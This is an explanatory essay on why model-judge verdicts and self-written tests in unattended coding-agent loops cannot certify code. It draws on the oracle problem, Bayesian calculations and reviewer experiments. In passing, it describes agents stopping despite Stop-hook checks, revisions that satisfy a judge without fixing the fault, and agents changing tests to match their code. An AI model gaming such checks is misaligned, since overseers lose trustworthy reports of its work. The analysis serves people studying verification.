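# Why a model judge's verdict and an agent's self-written tests cannot certify that code is correct

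## What an unattended coding loop accepts, and what certifying would require

A coding agent is a language model that reads files, edits code and runs commands in repeated steps to complete a request. Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex are two well-known examples. A programmer makes a request, such as "fix the failing tests", and reviews the result. Both products now also have a mode in which the agent continues unattended, sometimes for hours, so something other than a person has to decide when the work is done. Often a language model decides by reading the work, or the agent relies on tests that it wrote itself. How much either method can establish depends on what the loop checks before it stops and on what people mean by correct code.

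### How the loop runs and how it ends

The program around the model is a simple loop. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes the one in Codex. The program sends the model a prompt, and the model replies with either a final message or a request to use a tool, such as running a command. If the model requests a tool, the program runs it, appends the output to the prompt and queries the model again. The loop ends when the model sends a message with no tool request.

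In Anthropic's worked example for Claude Code, the user asks it to fix the failing tests in one file. The model runs the tests and gets three failures. It reads the source and test files, edits the source, and reruns the tests, and all three pass. It then reports the fix in a text-only reply, and the loop ends.

The loop ended because the model's last message contained no tool request. Bolin says only that the work is then complete "from the agent's perspective", and the last message may even be a question to the user. GitHub calls the loop of its own agent, Copilot, "purely mechanical", with the model deciding when to stop. GitHub also separates a signal that the agent has gone idle from a signal that the task is complete. It recommends the idle signal as the reliable one, but that signal shows only that the agent has stopped processing.

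An unattended loop is a coding agent that keeps working without a person checking in, and either decides for itself when to stop or learns this from another program. Codex got a command for this, `/goal`, at the end of April 2026. According to Willison's *Codex CLI 0.128.0 adds /goal* (2026), Codex loops until it evaluates the goal as completed or the budget runs out. OpenAI moved the feature from experimental to generally available on 21 May (gihyo.jp, 2026). OpenAI's *Follow a goal* says users can treat it as a background task they "don't need to monitor". People also use it on serious code. The security firm Trail of Bits, in *How we use /goal to find bugs in Patch the Planet* (2026), credits the command with every bug it submitted to the Rust programming language, including one in which the compiler produced wrong machine code.

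### Who decides that a goal is met

Claude Code also has a `/goal` command. The user types it with a completion condition of up to 4,000 characters, which serves as the first instruction too. Each time the agent finishes a turn, Claude Code sends the condition and the conversation so far to a second, smaller and faster model. If a command is still running in the background, the check waits. The second model returns one of three verdicts with a short reason. If the verdict is "not yet met", the agent goes back to work with the reason as guidance. If it is "met", Claude Code clears the goal and records it as achieved. If it is "impossible", Claude Code clears the goal and records a failure. Anthropic stresses that a fresh model decides whether the goal is complete, "rather than the one doing the work".

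That second model reads only what the agent has put into the conversation. It runs no commands and opens no files. Anthropic acknowledges this and advises users to write conditions that the agent's own output can demonstrate. "All tests in test/auth pass" is a good condition because the agent will run the tests and the result will appear in the transcript. Anthropic also suggests stating constraints, such as "no other test file is modified", but the evaluator has to check those from the conversation too. For a limit like "stop after 20 turns", the evaluator relies on the agent's reports of its progress.

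A model judge is a language model used to judge whether an output is correct or acceptable. Claude Code's evaluator is a model judge that checks only whether the condition holds, which does not necessarily mean the code is correct.

In Codex, the model that did the work also decides whether the goal is complete. OpenAI's *Prompting* says that the goal text is both the starting prompt and the completion criteria. When a turn ends with the goal still open, Codex prompts the model to continue. The prompt requires the model to compare the objective with concrete evidence (files changed, commands run, tests passed, benchmark output) before declaring the goal complete. The user or the system controls the budget and when the goal is paused, resumed or cleared, and OpenAI says that running out of budget does not count as finishing.

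OpenAI's slogan for the design is that the evidence decides. This seems a little generous, because the same model chooses which evidence to look at, gathers it and judges whether it is enough. OpenAI's how-to page says that Codex stops when "it's confident" it has reached the stopping condition. Still, the audit has a real advantage over Claude Code's evaluator, because the Codex model can open any file and rerun any command, even though it is checking its own code. Claude Code's evaluator did not write the code it judges, but it depends on the working model's account of that code.

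Claude Code also lets users take models out of the decision. A hook is an action that Claude Code runs at a fixed point in its cycle, and a Stop hook runs whenever the agent finishes responding. (Claude Code's `/goal` is itself a Stop hook that consists of a single model call.) If the hook is a script, it can run the test suite and block the agent from stopping if tests fail. According to Anthropic, exit code 2 blocks, and the agent gets the script's error message as feedback. Exit code 0 does not block. On most events, any other exit code counts as an error in the hook and the action goes ahead, unless the user has configured the hook to block on failure. Many test runners report failing tests with exit code 1, so a script that merely passes that code along may let the agent stop while tests are failing. Claude Code also overrides a Stop hook that has blocked eight times in a row without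 the agent using a tool in between. An agent can therefore stop without having passed its check, even when the check is a script.

Anthropic also offers a hybrid, an experimental hook that starts a second agent that can read files and run commands before giving a verdict. For production work, the company recommends scripts.

### A bill to split

Suppose the request is for a function that splits a total, in cents, among n payers. The shares must add up to the total, and any leftover cents go to the first payers, one each. Dividing the total by n gives a whole-number quotient q and a remainder r. The first r payers owe q + 1 cents and the others owe q. For 1000 cents among 3 payers, q is 333 and r is 1, so the shares are 334, 333, and 333.

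Here are three versions an agent might write. For 1000 cents split among 3 people, version A returns 333, 333, 333 and loses a cent. Version B returns 333, 333, 334, which adds up but charges the extra cent to the wrong person. Version C returns 334, 333, 333 and follows the rule throughout.

The agent also writes a test that checks that splitting 900 among 3 gives 300 each. All three versions pass, because they differ only in how they handle a remainder, and 900 divides evenly by 3. A hundred more tests with totals that divide evenly would not show which version the agent has.

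Suppose the user's condition was "implement the split function, with passing tests", and the agent wrote version A. The transcript shows one passing test, so Claude Code's evaluator will likely return "met". A Codex model auditing its own evidence finds the same passing test, and a Stop hook that runs the test suite lets the agent stop. None of these checks has malfunctioned, since the test does pass, but version A is now in the project and the agent's next hours of work may build on it.

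In the failing case, nobody had specified the correct output. If the user had set the condition "Splitting 1000 among 3 returns 334, 333, 333", the loop would have kept going until version A was gone, provided the agent really ran that case and showed the output. Both designs work best with this kind of condition, and both companies advise users to name a measurable end state and the command that proves it. Even a weak evaluator then only has to read a result, because the user has supplied the decisive fact.

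### Correct with respect to what

A specification is what the code must do, whether or not anyone has written all of it down. The written part here is two sentences long and leaves out what should happen with zero payers or with a refund, where the total is negative, but whoever uses the function will have expectations about both. Code is correct relative to a specification if it does what the specification requires on every input the specification covers. Version B breaks only the rule about the first payers, so if the request had required only that the shares add up, B would be as correct as C.

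A test runs the code on a chosen input and compares what happens with an expected result. Whatever supplies that expected result is the test oracle. A self-written test is one whose inputs and expected results come from the agent whose code it checks. In the bill example the agent's oracle was fine, because 900 among 3 really is 300 each, and the fault lay in the choice of input. A discriminating test passes on correct code and fails on the wrong code in question. The last phrase is needed because a test can discriminate against one mistake and be blind to another:

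| Test | Version A | Version B | Version C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 900 among 3 gives 300, 300, 300 | passes | passes | passes |
| 1000 among 3 gives shares that add up to 1000 | fails | passes | passes |
| 1000 among 3 gives 334, 333, 333 | fails | fails | passes |
| 1000 among 3 gives 333, 333, 334 | fails | passes | fails |

The bottom row shows a test an agent might write if it had misread the rule. The test makes both errors a check can make, passing version B, which is wrong (a false acceptance), and failing version C, which is correct (a false rejection). In an unattended loop, a false rejection wastes time and may lead the agent to "repair" working code, while a false acceptance ends the work with incorrect code accepted.

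Research on coding agents often uses two more kinds of test. A fail-to-pass test fails on the code before the required change and passes after a correct one. If version A were already in use and a customer had complained about the missing cent, the test that the shares add up to 1000 would be a fail-to-pass test for the repair. Version B would also pass it, so a test can detect the reported fault and still accept a wrong repair. Hidden tests, usually written by the project's developers, are tests that the agent neither sees nor edits. This prevents the agent from tailoring the code to the tests or changing the tests to match its code, but the tests still cover only a finite list of cases that somebody thought of.

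### The oracle problem

Software engineers had trouble determining what a program should output long before language models wrote code. William Howden introduced the term "test oracle" in 1978. Elaine Weyuker's *On Testing Non-testable Programs* (1982) covers programs for which no oracle exists, or for which working out the right answer is too hard to be practical. For example, someone may write a program to compute an answer that nobody knows. In *The Oracle Problem in Software Testing* (2015), Barr, Harman and colleagues define the general problem as distinguishing the desired behaviour for a given input from possibly incorrect behaviour. They observe that researchers had made many advances in generating test inputs automatically over nearly four decades, but that none of this work addresses what the program should do on those inputs.

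Their survey sorts the literature by the source of the oracle. An oracle may come from a formal specification or from another artefact, such as an earlier version of the system. It may also be implicit, as when a tester counts any crash as a fault without knowing the right answer. An agent that runs its code, sees no error message and moves on is using an implicit oracle, and versions A and B would both satisfy it. When nothing else is adequate, the last source is a person who knows the expectations and norms that nobody wrote down, but an unattended loop removes that person, at least until it stops.

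A check is "grounded" if it actually runs and its expected result comes from a source that the agent did not write and cannot change. A Stop hook that runs the agent's own test suite is not grounded, because the tests run but the agent wrote their expected results.

Barr and colleagues also define the two kinds of error precisely. They imagine a ground truth oracle G that always gives the right answer about any observed behaviour, though they add that nobody can know G except in the most trivial cases. An actual oracle D is sound if D(a) ⇒ G(a), meaning that it never accepts a behaviour a that is unacceptable. It is complete if G(a) ⇒ D(a), meaning that it never rejects a behaviour that is acceptable. They say that, in general, no oracle can be both sound and complete.

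These definitions apply to a single observed behaviour, but a loop has to accept or reject a whole program. The agent's oracle for 900 among 3 was sound on the one run it judged, and version A passed because no run used an input that would have exposed its fault. A check on code can fail because of a bad oracle or a missing input, and fixing one does not fix the other.

The survey also covers probabilistic oracles, which return a number between 0 and 1 instead of yes or no. If such an oracle beats a coin flip by a non-negligible margin on a given case, one can query it repeatedly and become as confident as one likes. A model judge's answers can vary from one attempt to the next, but repeated sampling helps only on cases where the judge has that margin. A judge that reliably misreads one kind of bug will misread it in most of a hundred samples.

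### Why passing tests leave a gap

The best-known statement about testing is computer scientist Edsger Dijkstra's remark in *Notes on Structured Programming* that program testing can be used "to show the presence of bugs, but never to ...". People often quote the line without his argument, which starts with a machine at his university that had a circuit for multiplying two 27-bit integers. Testing all 2⁵⁴ possible multiplications, at some tens of microseconds each, would take more than 10,000 years.

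For the same reason, the machine would perform only a negligible fraction of those multiplications in its lifetime. All of them still need to be right, because nobody knows in advance which ones it will perform, and programmers want to write "the product" without thinking about particular numbers. A feasible sample may miss whole classes of critical cases. The bill-splitting test, for example, missed every total that leaves a remainder.

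The newsletter essay *Testing can show the presence of bugs but not the absence* points out that the remark is not literally true of every program. Testing does show the absence of bugs in a function if one can try every input. The bill splitter comes close to this. With totals up to a million cents and up to 20 payers, there are about 20 million cases, which an ordinary computer can run in minutes. The results are also easy to check: the shares must add up to the total, no share may exceed the one before it, and the first and last may differ by at most a cent. Only one list of whole numbers meets all three requirements in each case. If every case passed, the function would be correct over that range, assuming it depends only on its two inputs. Most code that agents write also depends on other things, such as the contents of a database, the clock, or the order in which requests arrive, and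 then, as with the multiplier, there are too many cases to try.

Dijkstra thought testing was hopeless for establishing correctness as long as one treats the mechanism as a black box, a condition his famous line leaves out. His remedy was to look inside. In a lecture, *On the reliability of programs*, he granted that testing can show the presence of bugs "very effectively", and hoped that reasoning about a program's structure might one day reduce the number of necessary test cases to zero. This is an argument in favour of model judges, because a judge that reads the code can see, without running a test, that version A never uses the remainder. But Dijkstra asked for a demonstration that other people could follow and check, and a verdict of "met" with a one-line reason falls well short of that.

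### Two senses of "certify"

Certifying code means promising that it meets its specification, so that no one needs to check it further before accepting it. The term covers two rather different promises.

One kind of certification guarantees that a particular function, as it stands, meets its specification. An exhaustive test with a sound oracle can give this guarantee over a bounded range, and a proof can give it within the proof's assumptions.

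The other promise concerns a process. It sets a measured upper limit on the share of wrong outputs among those a given check accepts. Suppose a team picks 300 accepted outputs at random, examines each one thoroughly and finds no errors. It can then say with 95% confidence that less than about 1% of accepted outputs are wrong, because a rate of 1% or more would produce a clean sample less than 5% of the time. Factories certify batches of bolts this way. The limit doesn't guarantee that any particular output is correct, and it holds only for work like the work in the sample. The team also needs a better way than the check itself to find out which of the 300 are correct, which is the oracle problem again.

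The more components a program has, the lower the error rate for each must be. Dijkstra estimated that if each of N components is right with probability p, the whole program is right with a probability of roughly p to the power N. With p at 0.99 and a hundred components, that comes to about 37%. The formula assumes that errors are independent, which they often are not, but it shows why an error rate that sounds small for one function can be far too high for the code an agent writes overnight.

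An obvious objection is that almost nothing meets the standard set by the first sense. No finite test suite can guarantee that an ordinary program is correct, including the developers' hidden tests, and neither can a careful human reviewer. If "cannot certify" only means "cannot guarantee", it applies to nearly all software practice as much as to model judges and self-written tests, and nobody concludes from this that testing is a waste of time.

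The objection is right that these checks all fall short of a guarantee, but they can still differ enormously in what they add. The second sense gives a way to compare them, by measuring how often each check lets wrong code through. The test that 1000 among 3 gives 334, 333, 333 does not certify the function, because a version that gave every leftover cent to the first payer would pass it and then get 1001 among 3 wrong. But it does rule out versions A and B. The test with 900 rules out neither, so someone who was unsure which of the three versions the agent had written is just as unsure after seeing it pass.

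## What a fallible verdict tells you about one piece of code

A model judge's "met" is evidence that the code is correct, and the strength of that evidence depends on how often the judge wrongly accepts or rejects code. Let p be the share of all the agent's outputs that are correct, s the chance that the judge accepts a correct output, and f the chance that it accepts a wrong one.

### From a verdict to a probability

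Take 1,000 outputs with p = 0.8, so 800 are correct and 200 are wrong. A lenient judge with s = 0.95 and f = 0.85 accepts 760 of the correct outputs and 170 of the wrong ones. Of the 930 it accepts, 760 are correct, or 81.7%. In general, a share ps of all outputs is correct and accepted, and a share (1 − p)f is wrong and accepted, so

P(correct given accepted) = ps / (ps + (1 − p)f).

The agent's record alone already justified 80% confidence, so the lenient judge's acceptance adds less than two percentage points. A judge with the same s but f = 0.10 accepts 760 correct outputs and only 20 wrong ones, which raises confidence to 97.4%. Both judges accept 95% of correct code, so the difference comes entirely from how often they accept wrong code.

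The formula is Bayes' rule. In the odds form given in *Odds Law* (Aksu, 2026), an acceptance multiplies the odds that the code is correct by s/f. Here the odds start at 4 to 1. An acceptance from the lenient judge multiplies them by about 1.12, while one from the better judge multiplies them by 9.5, raising them to 38 to 1. The verdict changes nothing if s equals f, and a single acceptance shows that the code is correct if f is zero.

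The lenient judge rejects 40 correct outputs and 30 wrong ones, so more than half of the code it rejects is correct.

All this assumes that the judge's chance of accepting an output depends only on whether the output is correct. Real judges are much more likely to accept some wrong outputs than others, which matters a great deal once a loop starts retrying.

### Why agreement rates mislead

People often report a judge's quality as the share of its verdicts that are correct. The lenient judge is right about 79% of the 1,000 outputs, but a judge that accepts everything would be right about 80%. This measure becomes more misleading as agents improve. When 95% of outputs are correct, the judge that accepts everything scores 95%, slightly above the good judge's 94.75%.

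Youden's J, a statistic from medical testing, avoids this. It is s − f, the rate at which a judge accepts correct code minus the rate at which it accepts wrong code. The lenient judge has a J of 0.10 and the good one 0.85. A judge that accepts everything has a J of zero, whatever the share of correct code. *Balanced Accuracy* (Collot, Fraser and colleagues, 2025) recommends J for choosing between judges and gives a case in which ordinary accuracy picks the wrong one. Two judges looked for policy violations in a set where 8.3% of the examples were violations. One caught 76% of them and wrongly flagged 15% of the rest. The other caught 57% and wrongly flagged 8%. The second judge has the higher accuracy, 90% to 85%, because most examples are harmless, but the first has the higher J, 0.61 to 0.49.

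Their argument for J concerns comparisons between models. A judge accepts a share f + Jp of all outputs, so if two agents' true success rates differ by 10 percentage points, their acceptance rates under a judge with a J of 0.10 will differ by one point.

J can rank judges in the wrong order, however, when you are deciding whether to trust one accepted piece of code, because the acceptance formula depends on the ratio s/f and not on the difference. A strict judge that accepts half of correct code and 1% of wrong code has a J of only 0.49. With p = 0.8, the code it accepts is correct 99.5% of the time, a higher rate than for the judge with a J of 0.85, but it also rejects half of the correct code. *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (Iyengar, 2026) shows how rejecting correct code can hurt results on SWE-Bench Verified, a benchmark of real software issues. Filtering a single attempt per issue through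 a model judge lowered the share of issues resolved from 32.5% to 25.1%, because the judge rejected correct patches and there was no second attempt to use instead.

### Retrying until the judge accepts

An unattended loop does usually get a second attempt. Suppose it works on one task, makes a fresh and independent attempt each time, and stops at the first acceptance. Each attempt is accepted with probability a = ps + (1 − p)f. For attempt k to end the loop with correct code, the judge must reject the first k − 1 attempts and then accept a correct one, which has probability (1 − a)ᵏ⁻¹ps. Adding this up over N attempts gives

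P(loop returns correct code) = (ps/a) × (1 − (1 − a)ᴺ).

The second factor is the chance that the judge accepts anything within N attempts. Dividing by it leaves ps/a, the original formula. Retrying makes the loop more likely to return something, but the returned code is exactly as likely to be correct as code accepted on the first attempt. *When Can LLM Reasoning Reliably Reuse Intermediate Results?* (2026) derives the same result for the error among accepted steps.

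But agents work on many tasks, and some are harder than others. Suppose that on half the tasks each attempt succeeds 90% of the time and on the other half the agent never succeeds, with s = 0.9 and f = 0.2. The judge accepts 83% of attempts at the easy tasks, and nearly all of those are correct. It accepts 20% of attempts at the impossible ones, all wrong. With one attempt per task, 78.6% of accepted outputs are correct. After that, the easy tasks are mostly finished, and the tasks still being retried are mostly impossible ones:

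| Attempts allowed | Tasks with accepted code | Tasks with correct accepted code | Correct among accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 51.5% | 40.5% | 78.6% |
| 2 | 66.6% | 47.4% | 71.2% |
| 5 | 83.6% | 48.8% | 58.4% |
| 10 | 94.6% | 48.8% | 51.6% |
| Unlimited | 100% | 48.8% | 48.8% |

The second attempt already adds more wrong code than correct code, so if accepting wrong code does as much harm as accepting correct code does good, the loop should stop after one attempt. After five attempts, retrying adds almost no correct code but continues to add wrong code.

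Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan make this argument in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* (2024). They had models write solutions to HumanEval, a set of short programming problems, accepted whatever passed the benchmark's original tests, and then ran the accepted code on a much larger test suite. The share of wrong code among accepted solutions rose with the number of attempts. Each attempt was independent of the last, but models solved the easy problems within a few attempts, which left the hard ones to produce false acceptances. When a wrong acceptance was penalized four times as heavily as a correct one was rewarded, the best number of attempts was five or fewer for all four models they plotted, even when computation was treated as free.

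Assuming that half the tasks are impossible is extreme. Stroebl and colleagues also give a model with values they observed for Llama 3.1 8B. In it, 58% of tasks are easy and have an 87% success rate, 42% are hard and have a 13% success rate, and the check accepts all correct code and a quarter of wrong code. With those values, the calculation above gives a smaller decline in the share of accepted outputs that are correct, from 83.5% with one attempt to 71.6% with unlimited attempts.

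They also concluded that if a strong model's first attempt is correct more often than a weak model's accepted code, no number of retries lets the weak model match the strong one's accuracy.

*ROC-n-reroll* (Dorner, Chen and colleagues, 2025) later proved that the accuracy of such methods on a given problem depends on the shape of the judge's ROC curve, which plots s against f as the judge's acceptance threshold changes. Iyengar extended the retry formula to several models and to tasks of varying difficulty, and used a small labelled pilot to choose how many attempts and checks to run.

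### When the judge repeats its mistakes

The table also assumes that the judge has an independent 20% chance of being fooled on each attempt. Suppose instead that the agent makes the same mistake every time on an impossible task, and that the judge always accepts that mistake on one such task in five and never on the others. The average f is still 0.2, and one attempt still gives 78.6%. But unlimited retries now give 81.3%, because on four fifths of the impossible tasks the judge never accepts the agent's solution, and the loop runs until its budget is gone. Retrying therefore does less damage when the judge's errors are consistent than when they are random, as long as the agent doesn't vary its mistakes. If the agent tries different wrong solutions, it may eventually hit one that the judge accepts.

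Stable mistakes make repeated checks of the same code less useful. *Harnessing LLMs as Agents* (2026) models this by giving each candidate its own probability of acceptance. If every wrong output has a 20% chance of passing, requiring two independent checks to accept lets through 4% of wrong outputs. If instead 20% of wrong outputs always pass and the rest never do, two checks let through 20%, the same as one. Iyengar found something close to the second case on mathematics problems, where a third of the wrong answers got past at least six of eight model judges.

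### The same judge, asked again

Real judges fall somewhere in between. Yorke (2026), in *Behind Aggregate Scores*, had GPT-4.1 compare two models' answers to 500 prompts, then repeated the run with the same instructions, a fixed model version and the temperature (the setting for randomness) at zero. The outcome changed on 21.2% of prompts, but the overall score moved by only about one point because changes in opposite directions mostly cancelled out. A stable average therefore doesn't show whether the verdict on one output would stay the same in a second run.

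Other judges vary less. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) ran one judge five times over a set of graded chemistry answers, and only 2.9% of its verdicts ever changed, all on cases where its stated probability was close to one half. In *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026), a judge agreed with itself 86% of the time at a high temperature, while different judges agreed with one another only 76% of the time. None of these experiments tested whether to accept code, so the percentages may not apply to that decision.

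Random variation becomes dangerous when a loop treats any "accept" as final. Suppose a judge accepts 90% of correct code (s = 0.9) and 20% of wrong code (f = 0.2), and 80% of the code it reviews is correct (p = 0.8). After one "accept", the code is 94.7% likely to be correct. If the loop instead asks up to five times about the same unchanged code and stops at the first "accept", and the verdicts are independent, the chance of accepting wrong code rises from 20% to 67%, and confidence in accepted code falls to 85.6%. Claude Code's evaluator runs after every turn, so an agent that keeps working without fixing the real fault could get its code accepted by chance in much the same way. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) warns that rerunning an unreliable check until it passes fills a system's accepted work with work that passed by chance, and recommends recording every attempt.

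Taking a majority of several verdicts is safer than taking the first "accept", but it removes only the random part of the error.

### Correcting a judge with human labels

Since the judge accepts a share A = f + Jp of all outputs, someone who knows s and f can solve for the true share of correct ones:

p = (A − f) / J.

Epidemiologists have used this correction since 1978, and *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) applies it to model judges. The paper estimates s and f from a sample that people have labelled, and adds a confidence interval that covers the uncertainty in both the sample and the main data. In one of its examples, where s = 0.9, f = 0.3 and the judge accepts 30% of outputs, getting an interval narrower than 10 percentage points takes about 200 labels.

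The correction divides by J, so a small J magnifies any error in f. The lenient judge above accepts 93% of outputs, and the correction gives (0.93 − 0.85)/0.10 = 80%. Had the team estimated f as 0.87, it would have got 75%. The same two-point error with the good judge shifts the answer by half a point, so the correction is most reliable for judges whose verdicts need the least correcting.

The correction also fails if s and f were measured on a different model's outputs. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, measured one judge on biology questions and found a J of 0.09 for one model's answers and 0.38 for another's. Using one model's error rates to correct both could lead someone to conclude confidently that the better model was worse. Fiedler recommends measuring J separately for each model and reporting it before trusting any correction.

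*Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier* (Dorner, Nastl and Hardt, 2024) proves that if a judge agrees with the truth no more often than the evaluated model is right, no unbiased correction can reduce the number of labels needed by more than half, however many verdicts one collects. The paper's general bound depends on the correlation ρ between verdict and truth: n labels plus unlimited verdicts are worth at most n/(1 − ρ²) labels. For the lenient judge, 100 labels are then worth about 103. For the good judge they are worth about 306, which can exceed the factor of two because the judge agrees with the truth 94% of the time and the agent is right only 80% of the time. The paper accepts that judges can save more labels when checking is much easier than doing the task. Whether that holds for code is an empirical question, but the result does rule out calibrating a mediocre judge into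 a good one with very few labels.

A judge's own verdicts cannot replace the labels either. *When Can You Debias an LLM Judge?* (2026) argues that removing a bias using only verdicts requires an assumption about what the bias is, and proposes testing that assumption with a few trusted labels.

### A claim about a batch, and what breaks it

Defenders of model judges can reasonably reply that a judge doesn't have to be perfect as long as its error rates are known. If a team has measured p = 0.8, s = 0.95 and f = 0.10 on work like its own, it can expect about 20 wrong outputs among the 780 that the judge accepts from a thousand. Cutting the share of wrong code from 20% to 2.6% is a large improvement, and 2.6% is good enough for many purposes. This is certification in the second sense, a measured limit on the errors of a process.

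Estimating f takes a large labelled sample, because only the wrong outputs count towards the estimate. A sample of 300 outputs would contain about 60 wrong ones. If the judge accepted 6 of these, the 95% interval for f would run from roughly 4% to 20%, and confidence in an accepted output could be from 95% to 99%. The 97.4% figure is also an average over all the accepted outputs. It is a sensible degree of belief about one function if you know nothing else about it, but the verdict doesn't distinguish the 20 wrong outputs from the 760 correct ones.

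The claim also stops holding when conditions change, even if the judge stays the same. If the team moves on to harder work and p drops to 0.3, with s and f unchanged, accepted code is correct only 80.3% of the time. The error rates may well change too, since Iyengar found that a model judge of software patches was more lenient on easy issues.

Replacing the agent's model with a better one changes both p and f. In Iyengar's data on 17 models, the share of wrong HumanEval solutions that passed the original tests rose from 1.5% for the weak Vicuna-7B to 31% for the much stronger GPT-4o. A strong model's mistakes are harder to catch, but it makes far fewer of them, so this is consistent with the finding of Stroebl and colleagues that weaker models' accepted code is wrong more often. For example, if a check accepts all correct code, a weak model is right 10% of the time and f is 0.015, then 88%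 of accepted outputs are correct. If a strong model is right 90% of the time and f is 0.31, then 97% are correct. A team that upgraded its model but still used the old f in its estimate would expect almost no wrong code among accepted outputs, when about 3% would be wrong.

The value of f also changes when the agent revises its code in response to the judge's objections, because some revisions satisfy the judge without fixing the fault. A value measured on first drafts may therefore not hold in a loop. *Valid Stopping in Adaptive Generator-Verifier Loops* (Hegazy, Jordan and Dieuleveut, 2026) offers a partial remedy. Its method uses complete past runs in which every proposal has a true label, including proposals the agent adapted to get past the judge. From these runs it sets a stopping rule that keeps the expected share of wrong outputs among accepted ones below a chosen level, however the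 agent adapts within a run. The method was tested on protein design, with a structure predictor that needs less compute standing in for one that needs more. The guarantee requires new runs to come from the same distribution as the labelled ones, so a team that changes the model or the kind of request has to label runs again.

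## How well model judges tell correct code from wrong code

The hypothetical lenient judge in the earlier calculations, which accepted 95% of correct code and 85% of wrong code, closely resembles the best reviewer in a large experiment from November 2026. Another experiment that month found judges that accept only about 1% of wrong programs. Both experiments compared current models' verdicts with test results, but their wrong code came from very different sources.

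### Reviewing work that an agent had submitted as finished

Cuadron and Gupta (2026), in *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)*, gave coding agents requests drawn from the histories of 140 open-source Python projects and graded the results with hidden tests. For their review experiment they collected 109 wrong implementations from each of ten models. An implementation counted as wrong if it failed the tests for its own request or broke a test for something that already worked. They paired each one with a correct implementation of the same request by the same model, taken from another attempt. All ten models then reviewed all 2,180 implementations, one at a time and without knowing the author. Six of the reviewers did as follows:

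| Reviewer | Wrong code accepted | Correct code rejected | J | Pairs told apart |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 77.0% | 7.8% | 0.15 | 18.8% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 88.9% | 2.8% | 0.08 | 9.7% |
| Kimi K3 | 92.4% | 3.5% | 0.04 | 6.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 94.8% | 1.6% | 0.03 | 4.8% |
| GPT-5.6 | 54.9% | 41.5% | 0.04 | 12.9% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 40.4% | 58.4% | 0.01 | 8.6% |

Seven of the ten models were lenient and accepted 77% to 95% of the wrong implementations. The three GPT models were strict, but they also rejected 41% to 58% of the correct ones, and their rejections were almost no evidence that an implementation was wrong. GPT-6 Astra accepted the correct implementation and rejected the wrong one in 8.6% of pairs. J is the share of pairs a model judges this way minus the share it judges the opposite way, so GPT-6 Astra must also have rejected the correct implementation and accepted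 the wrong one in about 7 or 8% of pairs.

If 80% of an agent's outputs are correct, about 83% of those accepted by Opus 5.5, the best of the ten judges, would be correct. For GPT-6 Astra, the figure would be barely above 80%. More than half of the outputs that Opus 5.5 rejected would also be correct.

These reviewers could run the code as well as read it. Each worked in a fresh container, with up to 60 model calls and 45 minutes of running time for its commands, and could write and run tests before answering "accept", "reject" or "abstain". In 94% to 98% of reviews, the reviewer wrote tests that ran and exercised the code. However, the wrong implementation failed those tests and the correct one passed them in only 2% to 13% of pairs, depending on the reviewer.

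The result has limits. Cuadron and Gupta's paper does not include the instructions the reviewers received, and a different prompt might have made them stricter or more lenient. The sample also contains only requests that the model writing the code got right on another attempt, so it leaves out requests that model could never do.

More seriously, some of the faults lay outside the request under review. Suppose the request is to make the bill splitter handle tips, and the new code stops charging leftover cents to the first payers. A reviewer who knows only about the tips has less reason to object, although the old behaviour is visible in the project. In 38.5% of the agents' first failures on a project, every test for the new request passed and only earlier behaviour broke.

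Some of the labels are also doubtful. A model reran the suspicious cases in a wider pool of 4,787 failures and attributed 795 failures, about a sixth of the pool, to tests that were stricter than the request or conflicted with it.

If the reviewed sample had both of these shares, without overlap, and accepting such code did not count as a reviewer's error, a perfect reviewer would accept about 55% of the implementations labelled wrong. The lenient models accepted far more. Opus 5.5 would have missed the faults in at least about half of the remaining 45%, and Opus 4.8 in nearly nine in ten. The reviewers were probably somewhat better than the table suggests, but not nearly good enough for their acceptance to settle whether the code was correct.

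### Reviewing short programs with a planted fault

Judges look far better on small, self-contained programs. Jin and Chen (2026) found, in the journal *Automated Software Engineering*, that models reject many more correct programs when the prompt also asks for an explanation and a fix. Later that year, *What Do Explanations and Fixes Add to LLM Code Review?* (Farrag, 2026) repeated their study.

The programs are short Python functions from three public benchmarks, HumanEval, MBPP and QuixBugs, plus Java translations of the HumanEval functions. Each has a written requirement, a correct version and at least one buggy version. Farrag checked every program's label against the strongest public tests available. Six models from six companies, including Claude Haiku 5.5 and GPT-6 Luna, then judged 424 correct and 612 buggy programs without running any code.

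With a prompt that asked only for a verdict, the six models rejected 10.6% of the correct programs. They rejected 14.0% when the prompt also asked for an explanation, and 16.0% when it asked for an explanation and a fix (the full prompt). In comparisons of the same model on the same program, the full prompt raised the rejection rate by 5.4 percentage points over the verdict-only prompt, with a 95% interval from 4.0 to 6.7. The rate rose for all six models, from 2.6 points for GPT-6 Luna to 8.3 for Qwen 3.8 Flash. The models accepted about 1% of buggy programs with either the verdict-only or the full prompt.

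Farrag also added to the prompt the results of running the examples printed in the requirement, showing the expected and returned values. This lowered false rejections by only 1.5 points, which isn't surprising, because the printed examples are often the easy cases, like splitting 900 cents among 3. Better evidence can help much more. In *Groundability, Not Scale Alone*, which Farrag cites, Guo, Gu and colleagues (2026) gave six reviewers the official test results for a coding agent's patches. Five then rejected fewer acceptable patches, and two judged every patch correctly.

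### When the reviewer was right and the label was wrong

A judge's measured error is reliable only if the labels are correct, and Jin and Chen's released data had serious problems. The MBPP tests put their assertions in a function that was never called, so every program that loaded passed, including 252 of the buggy ones. The 533 MBPP pairs covered only 91 distinct requirements, so one bad label could count against a judge several times. More than half of the distinct buggy MBPP programs did not compile, mostly because of broken indentation, which judges were told in the prompt to ignore. In 28 of these, restoring the indentation left no known fault, but a judge that followed the prompt and accepted the program was marked wrong.

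Farrag removed these cases before computing the rates above. But passing a stronger set of tests does not prove a program correct either, so Farrag also searched for inputs that the requirement allows but on which a supposedly correct program fails. He found defects in 79 of the 424 "correct" programs, such as integer overflow and mishandled negative remainders. Under the full prompt, 135 of the 424 had been rejected by at least one reviewer, and 77 of those 135 were defective. For 39 of the defects, found in a systematic check of the rejected programs, Farrag looked at whether a reviewer had named the defect, and one had in 29 cases.

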